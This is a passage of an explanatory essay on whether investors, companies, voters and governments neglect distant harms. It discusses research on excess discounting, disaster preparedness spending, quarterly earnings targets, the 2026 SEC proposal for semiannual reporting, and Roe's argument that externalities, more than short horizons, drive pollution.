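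Investors may also discount too heavily. In *The Short Long*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Davies (2011) compared the share prices of 624 British and American companies with the dividends and prices that followed. They estimated x, the factor by which investors multiplied a payoff for each year of delay, after allowing for interest rates and risk. An x of 1 means no excess discounting. They found an x of 1.001 for 1985–1994 and 0.938 for 1995–2004, and concluded that investors were discounting by an extra 5% to 10% a year. At an x of 0.95, an investor would value a project that pays $10 a year for ten years at about $52 instead of $65, and so would reject it at a cost of $60 even though it is profitable.

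Haldane and Davies's estimates of x are less certain than their conclusion implies. When they estimated x separately for each year, the average over the two decades was 0.9935, which is close to no excess discounting. Yet their single estimate for the whole period was 0.937, about the same as for the second decade alone, even though the first decade showed no bias. Their estimate for technology companies in 1995–2004 is also hard to believe. It was 0.892, one of the lowest of any sector, in a period that included the dot-com boom, when investors paid enormous sums for companies with little or no profit.

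Medical research provides a clearer test, because some drugs need much longer trials than others. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) examined cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer when patients would survive for years anyway. In one pair of prostate cancer studies, the trial for advanced disease took 3 years and the trial for early disease took 18. Budish and colleagues counted nearly 12,000 trials open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 6,000 for patients whose cancer had not spread, and about 500 that aimed to prevent cancer.

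Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers had fewer trials because scientists had fewer good ideas for treating them. They looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators accept blood counts and similar measures in place of survival, so trials can be short even when patients live for a long time. Higher survival went with fewer trials for other cancers, but not for leukaemias and lymphomas. This is good evidence that the wait for results itself discourages research.

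Delay discouraged private companies more than public funders. When five-year survival was ten percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and the drop for privately funded trials was about 4.4 points larger. The decline among public funders, which have no shareholders, was therefore about two-thirds as large as the decline among private ones. Some of the decline is probably sensible, since a treatment that arrives sooner helps people sooner. Budish and colleagues also warn that many public trials test new uses for existing drugs, so they depend on what companies have already developed.

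The study can't show that company managers are short-sighted, because patents would produce the same pattern. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before their trials begin. A drug that takes 18 years to test leaves two years of protected sales, so even a perfectly patient company would prefer the three-year trial. Budish and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gap comes from each cause.

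### Is it risk, discipline or impatience?

Companies might have good reasons for high hurdle rates, most obviously the risk that distant profits never arrive. Summers (1986), in *Investment Incentives and the Discounting of Depreciation Allowances*, tested this using the tax deductions a company receives over several years for the cost of a machine. These deductions are close to certain, so economic theory says that the company should discount them at the rate on safe assets. Summers surveyed 200 large corporations and found that they typically used about 15%, which risk can't justify. Companies may just be applying one rate to everything, out of carelessness rather than impatience.

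Another reason organisations use high discount rates is that waiting has value. In *Corporate Investment Decision Practices And the Hurdle Rate Premium Puzzle*, Meier and Tarhan surveyed 127 companies and found hurdle rates above their cost of capital. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, attribute the gap to the option to defer investment. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to build a better one next year, so it requires a return above its cost of capital. This makes sense for factories, but the same reasoning can favour acting early on a slow harm, because waiting removes options if the damage is irreversible.

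A high discount rate can also restrain divisions that exaggerate their prospects and managers who want to build empires. The slides for *Sticky Discount Rates* list this among the possible reasons why executives leave their rates unchanged for long periods. *Presidential Address* (Graham, 2022) reports that finance chiefs regard their own companies' forecasts as reliable only two years ahead, which gives them grounds for such caution. But a high constant rate is a poor remedy for exaggeration, because it penalises a thirty-year project with honest forecasts far more than a three-year project with exaggerated ones.

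The evidence from share prices faces a related objection. *Are financial markets 'short-termist'?*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, says that Haldane and Davies assumed savers want the same return over every period, whereas savers may reasonably demand more for tying up money for longer. In their formal test, Haldane and Davies did let the safe interest rate vary with the length of the loan, but they held each company's risk premium constant over future years. If investors reasonably want a larger premium for distant profits, this would appear in the test as short-sightedness.

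Even if all these objections failed, the company studies would show that discounting is excessive, not that it is hyperbolic. Haldane and Davies apply their x once for every year of delay, so it works like a higher constant rate. At an ordinary rate of 8.5%, an x of 0.95 amounts to discounting at 14.2%. An investor who discounts this way rejects too many long projects but never approves one and then backs out. People often call any strong impatience "hyperbolic", but a company with time-inconsistent preferences has a reason to want a commitment device, which a merely impatient company will refuse.

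A discount rate that changes from year to year does not by itself prove that an organisation discounts hyperbolically. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* sets out a general formula in which each calendar year has its own discount factor. A company that expects a credit squeeze in 2030 may discount that year heavily and still keep to its plans. Reversals arise when the rate depends instead on how far away a date is when the decision is made.

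A 2011 survey that Haldane and Davies cite found that most of the participating executives at large British companies preferred £250,000 tomorrow to £450,000 in three years, which implies a discount rate of over 20%. To find out whether their discounting was hyperbolic, the researchers would also have had to offer the same people a choice between £250,000 in five years and £450,000 in eight. Switching to the larger sum would suggest hyperbolic discounting, because their preference would reverse as the dates approached, while choosing the smaller sum again could simply mean they were very impatient.

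Laboratory researchers do ask such paired questions, but their usual method may understate the bias. Most experiments give each participant many choices and then carry out one at random, so any single answer probably won't count. Reddinger (2025) made the consequence immediate and certain, and found far greater present bias. A person with a β of 0.9 would pay £10 now for a later benefit of just over £11, but a person with a β of 0.3 would want more than £33. If officials behave like Reddinger's participants, a survey of their intentions will be a poor guide to what they do on the day the money is due, and their own present bias may matter more than any effect of averaging. But the participants chose for themselves, and nobody has yet run the same test on people who spend an organisation's money.

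## Do elections make governments neglect distant harms?

Preventing a slow harm is a *policy investment*, a policy that imposes costs now for larger benefits much later. The usual argument is that elections discourage such investments because voters pay the cost before the next election, receive most of the benefit after it, and reward governments only for what they have seen. In the groundwater example, five elections would pass before prevention avoided any damage. The government might lose votes over the taxes and would gain none for the clean water, so even a patient politician who wanted to stay in office would have a reason to delay the work.

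Any step of this argument can fail. A government can borrow the money so voters pay later, and some benefits arrive quickly. Voters may also reward a sensible plan before it produces results, and some governments have raised pension contributions decades before they needed the money. Most of the research concerns the last step, what voters reward and why.

### Do governments time the economy to elections?

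The economist William Nordhaus published the best-known theory of electoral timing, the *political business cycle*, in 1975. The Independent Institute suggests that President Nixon's re-election campaign may have inspired it. Nordhaus (1989) traced the theory to the fact that "voters care about the economy while politicians care about power". In the model, a government can reduce unemployment for a while by stimulating the economy, but inflation rises later. Because voters judge the government mainly on recent conditions, it stimulates the economy before the vote, deals with the inflation afterwards, and relies on voters to forget the pain by the next election.

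Suppose voters give full weight to the election year and give each earlier year half the weight of the year after it. A boom worth one point in the election year earns the government the full point. A slump worth two points in the following year comes three years before the next election year, so the government loses only a quarter of a point. The government gains even though the country is worse off. This happens because voters discount the past, and they need not be impatient about the future.

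The evidence for such cycles is mixed. Dubois, in a survey of the research, notes that Åkerman linked short American business cycles to the four-year presidential term in 1947, using data from 1830 to 1945. Voters do seem to respond to the economy. *Historical Political Business Cycles in the United States* describes an equation, based on little more than growth and inflation, that correctly predicted the winner in 15 of 16 presidential elections from 1916 onwards. But the same article reports that studies of contemporary elections have given Nordhaus's theory little support. A government may want a boom just before an election but be unable to produce one in time.

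Governments control their budgets more directly. In a 2005 study of 68 democracies, Adi Brender and Allan Drazen found that deficits tended to grow in election years, but the pattern disappeared when they excluded new democracies. They suggested that voters with more experience of elections and better information about the budget are harder to win over with extra spending.

This is encouraging news about budgets, but it provides little evidence about slow harms. When the benefits of prevention are decades away, a government has about as much reason to postpone it in an election year as in any other, so economists would not find an election cycle in this kind of neglect.

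### Do voters reward prevention?

Natural disasters offer a more direct test, because a government can spend money before or after a flood. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared votes in American counties at the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. Relief spending was mostly direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and planning for hurricanes.

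The analysis followed each county over time and controlled for national swings and the county's previous vote. When relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points in that county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and the top of the 95% confidence interval was less than a sixth of the effect of relief.

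Federal spending also favored relief over preparedness, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Relief money went disproportionately to counties that had supported the president's party at the previous election, while preparedness money showed no such pattern.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness is worth about $15 in avoided damage. They found that 1% more preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%. The extra spending came to $6.7 million and the avoided damage to $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar. The $15 estimate also includes savings in later terms, using an interest rate of 4% and assuming that preparedness loses 6% of its value each year.

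The margin of error on the damage estimate alone means the $15 figure could be anything from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project on the list would probably save less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. Even so, saving $3 for every $1 spent would be a good return.

Some of Healy and Malhotra's own checks suggest that short-sightedness may not explain why American voters fail to reward spending on disaster preparedness. Preparedness projects that started and finished within a single presidential term won no votes either, and voters did not respond more to spending in the final year before an election than to spending over three years. Relief that went to individuals won votes, but relief that went to whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, had no detectable effect. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so it is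 hard to tell whether voters undervalue prevention or just reward payments to individuals.

Public interest in prevention can also fade quickly. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the levees and planned to finish by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of the city's residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions in the two surveys differed slightly, but that can hardly explain so large a fall.

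### What do voters say they want?

Voters may want prevention and still not reward it. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. They reminded people that higher spending might mean higher taxes. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Prevention had majority support even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. The results were similar in 2023, when Covid was less prominent.

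The researchers tested whether these opinions were real. Before mentioning prevention, they asked people to write down their thoughts about disaster spending, and 30% brought up prevention while 33% brought up relief. They also had some people hear the case for relief before the case for prevention. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for putting prevention first was 0.72 in that group and 0.80 among people who heard only the case for prevention.

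They then tested a harder trade-off with imaginary governors seeking re-election. One had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention. Another had left prevention spending unchanged to avoid those tax rises and cuts. Respondents also rated two governors who had made the same choices about relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's standing 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

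Real ballots offer some support. Gilens and colleagues found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. State legislatures had referred 11 of these to voters at general elections. Nine of the 11 (82%) passed, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures referred to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2016, but one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. Some of the votes also followed a disaster. California's $4.1 billion flood-control bond passed easily in 2006, the year after Katrina, although experts had called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" well before the hurricane.

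Gilens and colleagues think prevention goes unrewarded mainly because voters rarely hear about it, since news coverage concentrates on the damage and the rescue. Politicians also underestimate how much voters care about prevention, so they may not bother to publicise it. The researchers cite a survey in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

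The surveys and the election results can be reconciled. Every respondent in the governor test knew exactly what the governor had done, and none received a relief cheque, whereas few real voters know what Washington spent on flood control in their county. The surveys are good evidence that informed voters would accept the cost of prevention, but weaker evidence that prevention would decide many votes in a real election, where voters have many other concerns.

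Project Impact, an American programme of the late 1990s, offers tentative evidence that publicity may help governments win votes for disaster preparedness. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for such work and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

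Information about prevention can also change how much people support it. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and gave them different facts about what preparedness would cost and how well it would work. Support was higher when preparedness cost less or worked better. Personal experience of disasters was not consistently related to support. More patient people were more willing to pay for preparedness, so information is unlikely to be the only influence.

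### Are voters impatient, or do they doubt the promise?

Preparing for floods can pay off within a few years, but slow harms take decades, so even well-informed voters may discount the benefits of preventing them. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) found that Americans discounted delayed benefits largely because they doubted the benefits would arrive, and showed little sign of plain impatience. They were unsure whether a policy would work so far ahead and whether later politicians would stick to it.

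This kind of doubt is often reasonable, since even governments that sincerely make long-term plans may abandon them when the time comes.

*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2008), an earlier conference paper, describes an experiment with 1,067 Americans. Participants read about a reform of Social Security, the public pension system, that would raise taxes and cut benefits slightly now to avoid larger tax rises and cuts later. Some read that the system would be in trouble in 5 years, others in 10 or 40. Support for the reform was about 10 points lower on a 100-point scale in the 40-year group than in the 5-year group. This is a moderate effect, about as large as that of having a college degree. It may be an underestimate, because half of the 40-year group said afterwards that the trouble was no more than 20 years away.

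Trust seemed to explain the difference. Among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, moving the benefits from 5 to 40 years away cut willingness to pay by about 18 points. Among those who thought it wasted less, the delay had no detectable effect. But this result is fragile, because it was clear only when participants were asked whether they would be willing to pay, and only for one of three measures of trust. Jacobs and Matthews also tried to reduce doubt by telling some participants that experts agreed the plan would work, but this barely changed their beliefs.

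A Finnish experiment in 2019 found less discounting of delayed benefits. Researchers showed 830 people pairs of imaginary policies that differed in timing, cost and several other respects. Benefits that arrived in 5 to 10 years were as popular as benefits within two years. A wait of 20 to 30 years reduced support by 3.7 percentage points, whereas a large tax rise reduced it by about 19 points. People who trusted politics more were not significantly more patient.

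This result is a weaker challenge to Jacobs and Matthews than it seems. Only 87 of the Finns had high political trust, too few to detect a modest difference. The descriptions also stated each policy's chance of success. If distrust works by making people doubt that benefits will arrive, telling them the odds removes much of its effect. Knowing the odds may also explain why the Finns minded the delay so little.

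British respondents were less willing to accept long delays. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people to choose between policies that would save lives after delays of up to a century. People aged 55 or over were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that would save lives in 50 years than one that would do so in 10. Support did not drop any further at the point where respondents could expect to be dead, so simple self-interest is a poor explanation, and Barnfield considers uncertainty more likely.

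People in the same experiment cared more about how many lives a policy saved than about when it saved them. They much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the distant future to saving 500 in their own lifetimes. But that choice requires little patience. The larger number is 200 times the smaller, so even someone who discounted the future at 5% a year for a century would make the same choice. Someone using that rate would still reject prevention in the groundwater example.

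Voters may also doubt that prevention works more than they distrust politicians. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked 810 people in a flood-prone part of Malawi to choose between imaginary parliamentary candidates. Candidates gained more support from attending meetings about relief than from working on a preparedness plan. But a plan that had limited flood damage won about as much support as a donation to the village. Evidence that a candidate was corrupt did not significantly change how much support preparedness work earned, so fear of corruption doesn't seem to explain the difference. People apparently expected the work to achieve little.

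### Would longer terms help, or no elections at all?

If elections come too soon, longer terms of office are an obvious remedy. How much they would help depends on why prevention goes unrewarded.

Voters are impatient, but surveys suggest only moderately so. With longer terms, more of a policy's benefits would arrive before the next election. That could help with policies that take five or six years to produce benefits, but not with the groundwater. Healy and Malhotra's results are discouraging even for disasters, because voters did not reward projects that a president had finished within one term.

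Lack of information is the best explanation for why governments favor disaster relief over prevention, because the preference for relief disappears when people know what a politician has done. Two more years in office would not help people learn about a flood that was prevented. Publicity might help, and so might regular public reports on what governments have spent and what damage they have avoided.

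The evidence for distrust as an explanation is mixed, and longer terms could either reduce distrust or increase it. Politicians would have more time to keep their promises, but voters would have fewer chances to remove those who broke them. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, argue that support for public investment depends on whether institutions make people confident that they will get the benefits. One way to create that confidence is a rule that reserves the money for its original purpose, which can stay in force longer than any term of office.

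The claim that politicians misread voters has the thinnest evidence. Gilens and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which local politicians supported long-term investment more if they believed voters looked beyond the short term. But politicians who favour such investment may persuade themselves that voters agree. And a politician who thinks prevention wins no votes may be wrong about what voters want, but is right that it won none between 1988 and 2004. Longer terms would not correct politicians' misreading of voters, though they would have to act on it less often.

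Longer terms seem to make politicians work harder. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi studied Argentina's Congress, where lotteries had given some members longer terms than others. Those with longer terms did more legislative work, apparently because they had more time to benefit from the results. But the terms differed by only a few years, so this is evidence about work that brings benefits soon.

Abolishing elections would remove the electoral reason for delay, but an unelected ruler does not necessarily have a longer horizon. A ruler who expects to govern for thirty years has some reason to prevent damage twenty years away, but one who fears a coup next spring has very little. Democracies also tend to be richer, which makes fair comparisons difficult, so the strongest evidence comes from countries that change from one system to the other. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries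 between 1960 and 2010 and found that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20% in the long run, with signs of more investment and schooling. This makes it hard to argue that elections generally deprive countries of investment. But economic growth can add to slow harms such as climate change, so the result does not show which kind of government is better at preventing them.

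## Does quarterly reporting make companies neglect distant harms?

Listed companies answer to investors far more often than governments answer to voters. Critics of quarterly reporting argue that managers put the next set of results ahead of work whose benefits come later, which would include preventing slow harms. There is good evidence that profit targets lead some companies to cut research. The evidence against quarterly reporting itself is much weaker, and switching to reports every six months would do very little about damage thirty years away.

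### How an earnings target works

An *earnings target* is the profit that investors expect a company to report. It usually comes from profit forecasts published by analysts who follow the company. When the results come out, the financial press compares them with the typical forecast, so a company can't miss its target without people noticing.

Suppose analysts expect a company to make a profit of $100 million for the year and, with a month to go, it is on course for $98 million. The chief executive can close the gap by cutting $2 million from research. Under American accounting rules, companies deduct research spending from profit immediately, so every dollar cut adds a dollar to this year's profit. Cancelling a $2 million machine would help much less. If the machine lasts ten years, accountants spread its cost over those years and deduct only about $200,000 in the first. Companies generally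 deduct routine maintenance immediately too, so cutting it also raises profit right away.

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed others to find out why an earnings shortfall of even 2% matters. The executives believed that investors expect any well-run company to "find the money" to cover a small gap. They thought a company that misses by a cent or two per share looks as if it has already used up its reserves and is hiding something worse. One executive compared a miss to seeing one cockroach and assuming there are hundreds more behind the walls.

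Managers also have personal reasons to avoid missing targets. In the survey, 77% agreed that meeting targets helps the management team's outside reputation, while only 40% thought it helped employees earn bonuses. Companies often set their internal bonus targets above the analysts' forecasts, so meeting the forecast doesn't guarantee a bonus. The executives feared damage to the share price and to their own careers more than the loss of a bonus.

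### What executives admit to

In the survey's best-known result, 78% of the executives said they would give up some long-term value for smooth earnings, though mostly in small or moderate amounts. Executives want to avoid ups and downs from one period to the next because they believe investors see a company with volatile profits as risky. People often misquote the 78% as the share who would damage their company to hit a quarterly target, which is a different aim.

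Graham and colleagues also asked the executives what their companies might do if, near the end of a quarter, they seemed likely to miss an earnings target. About 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if that meant a small loss of value. Only 8% would change their accounting assumptions.

The researchers then described a project that would return 16% a year at a company that paid 12% for its capital, so it was worth doing. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. The executives estimated how likely their company was to go ahead.

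| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is the same in every row, so the drop from 80% to 59% comes from missing the target. High hurdle rates could explain why some companies would refuse a 16% return in the first row, but not why more would refuse it in the second. This drop is the survey's most useful result on short horizons, because the executives were turning down an investment that was good by their own company's standards.

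The survey is old and asked about hypothetical choices. Only about one in ten of the people approached took part, and a third of the final sample filled in the form at a New York conference in November 2003. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom were recent, and a new law had made executives certify their accounts. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made managers more willing to cut real spending than to adjust the books, or just more willing to admit to it. They also suspect that the true figures are higher, since few people like to confess to destroying value. That is plausible, but blaming the stock market also gives executives an excuse for their decisions.

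### Do companies really cut research?

Company accounts can help check what executives say. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2022) compared listed American companies that had just met analysts' profit forecasts with those that had just missed them, using data on about 1,500 companies between 1990 and 2018. Profits bunch at or just above the forecasts, with relatively few just below, a pattern that luck alone would not produce.

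Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met their forecasts than at those that just missed. Spending on advertising, administration and similar items grew 3.5 points less. Investment in buildings and equipment showed no clear difference, as expected from the accounting rules. The companies that just met their forecasts also had 23% lower growth in patents over the next four years, which suggests they had cut real research and not just relabelled it.

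Managers had reason to fear narrowly missing forecasts. Chief executives and finance chiefs at companies that just met forecasts earned 3.6% more than those at companies that just missed. They were also 3.6 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year, when the average departure rate was 12.3%. Their companies' shares did about 4.4% better over the ten days that Terry measured.

Terry warns that these comparisons are not causal. Companies in good underlying health can more easily absorb a last-minute cut, so they may be overrepresented among those that just meet their targets. However, the direct effect of research spending on profit cannot explain the result. Companies that happen to spend more on research will miss their targets more often, but a dollar of research lowers profit by a dollar on either side of the target. That would produce a gradual difference between companies,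 whereas Terry found a jump at the target itself.

### How targets can help shareholders and hurt everyone else

Terry built a model of the economy to explain why owners keep profit targets even if the targets make companies cut useful research. In the model, managers enjoy running large research programmes, partly for the prestige, so they spend more on research than is good for shareholders. Boards respond by penalising managers who miss a profit target. In the model, this pressure makes companies worth about 1% more, but it slows growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers social welfare by about 1%.

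All of this can be true at once. Suppose a project costs $10 million and will bring the company profits with a present value of $9 million, while other companies and their customers will gain $3 million from the knowledge it produces. If a manager who wants the prestige goes ahead anyway, shareholders lose $1 million but society as a whole gains $2 million. If pressure to hit a profit target leads the manager to drop the project, shareholders are $1 million better off than if it had gone ahead, and everyone else is $3 million worse off. Growth also slows, because later researchers can't build on the knowledge the project would have produced.

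A loss of 0.05 points a year would compound, leaving output about 0.25% lower after five years and 1.5% lower after thirty. Terry compares the welfare loss with estimates of the welfare lost to recessions and booms, which range from 0.1% to 1.8%.

The gain to shareholders is less well supported than the cut in research, because the model largely assumes the gain. Boards in the model choose whatever pressure makes the company most valuable, and they could choose none, so the pressure can't make shareholders worse off. Terry does estimate the size of the gain, partly from how tightly profits cluster around forecasts. If real managers tend to spend too little on research rather than too much, the same pressure would hurt shareholders as well.

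Terry uses "short-termism" for the pressure to hit targets. The shareholders in the model aren't short-termist in the narrower sense of giving up later gains for early ones that are smaller by their own measure. Most of the social loss is an externality. The lost research might have led to a cleaner fuel or to a better way of extracting oil, so losing it could either worsen slow harms or reduce them.

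### Would less frequent reports help?

Terry's evidence can't show whether quarterly reporting does any damage, because the targets are forecasts of profit for the whole year. A company that reported only once a year would still have such targets. To measure the effect of reporting frequency, researchers have to look at companies whose frequency changed.

Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam (2018) studied American companies between 1950 and 1970, as they moved from annual reports to half-yearly and then quarterly ones. Companies that began reporting more often substantially reduced their investment compared with companies that kept the same schedule. The researchers concluded that short-sighted management was the most likely reason. This is the best evidence against frequent reporting, but it comes from a stock market with far fewer professional investors and much less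 information between reports than today's.

A more recent test comes from Britain, where regulators required listed companies to publish quarterly updates from 2007 and dropped the rule in 2014. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shiva Rajgopal (who also worked on the 2003 survey) found that neither change had a noticeable effect on how much companies invested. More companies did begin publishing forecasts of their own results after the rule came in, so some managers paid more attention to near-term expectations.

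The British result also has weaknesses. The quarterly updates could be brief descriptions without full accounts, so they may have put less pressure on managers than American reports do. Fewer than 10% of companies had stopped publishing them by the end of 2015, so the rule's removal provides little evidence about what happens when companies report less often. It does show what may happen when a government makes quarterly reporting optional.

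Another approach is to compare listed companies with private ones, which face no stock-market targets. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) found that private American companies invested more than similar listed ones and responded more strongly when their opportunities improved. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to profit news, which fits the idea that targets are responsible. But listed companies also differ in who owns them and in how closely those owners can watch the managers, and less frequent reporting would change neither. Researchers also disagree about which group invests more. Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) used American tax returns and found that listed companies did, particularly in research.

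The studies make it likely that stock-market pressure reduces some investment, but they leave real doubt about whether quarterly reporting is the cause. The British experience is probably the better guide to a modern reform that lets companies choose whether to report quarterly.

### The American proposal of 2026

The United States is now considering such a reform. Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* that President Trump called for an end to compulsory quarterly reports in September 2025, and that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), fast-tracked the idea as part of a plan to "make IPOs great again". An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The SEC published its proposal on 5 May 2026.

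The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) would let a company choose each year to file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, in addition to its annual report. The SEC required half-yearly reports from 1955 until 1970, when it switched to quarterly ones. Investors would still get some news between reports, because companies must now announce many important events within four business days.

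The SEC's main argument is about cost and flexibility. Companies would spend less time preparing reports and could give more attention to strategy, and lower costs might persuade more of them to list. A biotechnology company with no sales, for instance, has little to report each quarter because its investors are waiting for clinical trial results. The Managed Funds Association (2026) reports that the SEC estimates about $394 million a year in benefits and $159 million in costs. The benefits average about $66,000 for each of the 5,976 companies that must file quarterly reports.

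The SEC cites the survey by Graham and colleagues and accepts that fewer reports could ease short-term pressure on managers. But it considers this less likely to affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years, and says executive pay and companies' own profit forecasts may matter more than the reporting cycle. Supporters of less frequent reporting go further. FCLTGlobal (2026), an organisation that promotes long-term investment, argues that the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions and attracts short-term investors.

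Most investor groups that responded opposed the SEC's proposal. The Council of Institutional Investors said in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) that quarterly reports give investors a "reality check" on share prices, and disputed that they deter companies from listing. In a joint letter published by Americans for Financial Reform (2026), 24 investors, unions and public interest groups rejected the claim that the change would encourage long-term strategy. Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that financial advisers' organisations worried about higher costs and wider information gaps between investors.

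The public had sent more than 108,000 submissions by 18 July, 255 of them in favour, according to a tracker built by Tzachi Zach of Ohio State University and cited by the CFA Institute (2026), a body for investment professionals. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a page from the campaign Keep It Quarterly, puts the total above 200,000 by August, with 99% opposed. Its title refers to Atkins's explanation for the letters. These totals include form letters, and they measure how many people object rather than whether the objections are right. By contrast, 75% of the 183 listed companies in a 2019 Nasdaq survey, which the SEC cites, favoured half-yearly reports. Each side has an interest, because companies pay for the reports and investors use them.

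In *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, published by Knowledge at Wharton on 24 November 2026, four Wharton professors argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. One of them, Richard Lambert, co-wrote a 2007 study that the SEC cites on a central risk, that investors with less precise information will demand a higher return.

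That risk matters especially for long-term projects, because a higher required return works like a higher discount rate. If the required return rose from 8% to 8.5%, the present value of a dollar of profit thirty years away would fall from about 9.9 cents to 8.7 cents, a loss of 13%. The SEC does not predict a rise of that size, but even a small one could offset some of the patience the reform is meant to encourage.

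In late November 2026, SEC records still listed the rule as a proposal, and the commissioners must vote again before it can take effect. SEC rules have taken about 18 months on average to go from proposal to final version, according to Bloomberg's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Plan Advances to White House for Review* (2026). At that pace, the rule would be final in November 2027, although Atkins wants to move faster.

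### What three more months could do

Less frequent reporting would help most with spending that soon pays for itself. A repair in March that recovers its cost by June lowers first-quarter profit but not half-year profit, so a manager with a half-yearly target has no reason to put it off.

Reporting twice a year instead of four times might also slow down harms that build up inside a company. Managers who cut maintenance before every deadline can end up in the capability trap, where breakdowns take up the time needed to prevent them. With fewer deadlines, they would have fewer reasons to make such cuts. But each deadline might also matter more. The SEC expects that share prices could move in bigger jumps if news arrives less often, and managers who fear a larger fall may cut more maintenance before each report.

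Whether a company reports quarterly or half-yearly makes almost no difference for a harm thirty years away. Suppose a company rather than a government had to spend the £10 million a year that would keep chemicals out of the groundwater. This would take £2.5 million off each quarter's profit or £5 million off each half-year's, and £10 million off the annual profit in either case. The benefit would come thirty years later, after 120 quarterly reports or 60 half-yearly ones. At the departure rate in Terry's data, about 2% of today's chief executives and finance chiefs would still be in their jobs to report it.

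Changing how companies pay their managers could affect long-term decisions more than changing when they report. In a CFA Institute survey, 85% of investors thought incentives and pay were significantly more important for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting. Investors have their own reasons to defend quarterly reports, but the SEC largely agrees with them on this point. Yet even tying pay to profits in 2056 would do little about harm to other people, which is the legal scholar Mark Roe's objection.

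## Is the cause the time horizon, or who bears the cost?

Roe (2022), in *What is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, argues that critics confuse two problems when they blame pollution and climate change on the stock market's short time horizon. The first is true short-termism, in which a company damages its own future, for example by cutting promising research to raise this year's profit. The second is harm to others. A company that pollutes a river keeps the profit while other people suffer the damage, so it has much the same reason to pollute whether it plans for the next quarter or the next century. Roe's examples include the big oil companies, which already plan decades ahead, and people who drive to work, whose own emissions barely affect them.

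Short horizons and costs that fall on others need different remedies. Governments could try to lengthen market horizons by taxing share trading or by protecting executives from shareholders. Roe expects longer horizons to have "little or no impact on climate change", because polluting would remain just as profitable, and favours a carbon tax instead. In ECGI's *Does stock market short-termism make capitalism irresponsible?*, a shorter version of the argument, he suggests that politicians prefer lengthening horizons because attacking the stock market pleases voters, while taxing petrol loses votes.

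Roe also doubts that true short-termism does much damage. His book concludes that the stock market causes at most a minor problem, according to *Missing the Target*, a favourable review by Gosling (2022). This is hard to accept in full, given the evidence that companies cut research to meet profit targets, but the argument about pollution doesn't depend on it.

### Two ways to reject a good bargain

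Suppose a harm will cost 100 and preventing it costs 10. A company that bears only 1 of the 100 will not spend the 10, even if its time horizon is unlimited and it doesn't discount future costs. Suppose instead that a whole society will bear the 100 in forty years. If the society discounts at 7% a year, the harm counts as 6.7 today, so the society won't spend the 10 either. At 3% the harm counts as 30.7, so the society will spend the 10.

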